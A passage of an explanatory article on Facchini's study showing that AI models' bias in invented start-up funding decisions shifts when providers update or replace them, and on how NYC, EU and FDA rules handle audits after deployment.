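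This evidence is suggestive but not strong. It comes from one model, and none of the nine changes was individually significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and the number of tests. Joint tests of this kind can also overstate significance with only 36 names. Facchini had not recorded which model answered the calls in 2025, so identifying it relies on the code that made them. The outputs can't show whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it delivered it.

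There is better evidence that a replacement model needs a new audit. All four original models differed significantly from their successors in their pattern of preferences. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often and gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who relied on the old result would have looked for bias mainly in the amounts and could have missed the larger gap in funding decisions. However, except for OpenAI's models, each comparison is between an original in 2025 and a successor in 2026, so the passage of time could also explain some of the difference.

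Models can also change within weeks. Between September and October 2026, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88. In October, Google began sending requests for one of its models to a newer version.

The direction of the bias was stable. In all 16 runs that used the original pitch, founders from elite universities got more money than other founders, and women got more than men. An audit of several models can therefore still support a broad claim about what such models tend to do after its exact figure for any one of them is out of date. Facchini doesn't claim that the elite advantage is unfair, since a good degree may be relevant to an investor. The study measures unequal treatment rather than errors, because nobody knows which of the invented start-ups would have succeeded.

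Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or withdraw a model, and that they can edit the documents containing these promises. The study recommends recording the exact model version with every response and running a new audit whenever the model changes. This is practical for an audit with invented founders, which needs 5,400 calls per model and no real outcomes, but a hospital would have to wait for new diagnoses before it could repeat its audit.

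### What the law requires after deployment

New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers can rely on the result for up to a year, even though the provider could replace the model behind the tool in that time. The required figures compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, or how highly it scores them. They don't measure errors, so a tool could pass while choosing the wrong people from every group.

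As Facchini notes, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that the systems conform to its rules and to monitor them after sale. High-risk uses include hiring and many medical devices. The Act covers accuracy as well as bias, but doesn't specify which error rates to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

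In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault but not the error rate for any group, because nobody reports the patients for whom the device worked. They are also likely to miss the errors that matter most in screening. If a model classifies an ill patient as healthy and a doctor finds the disease two years later, the doctor may never connect the delay with the model.
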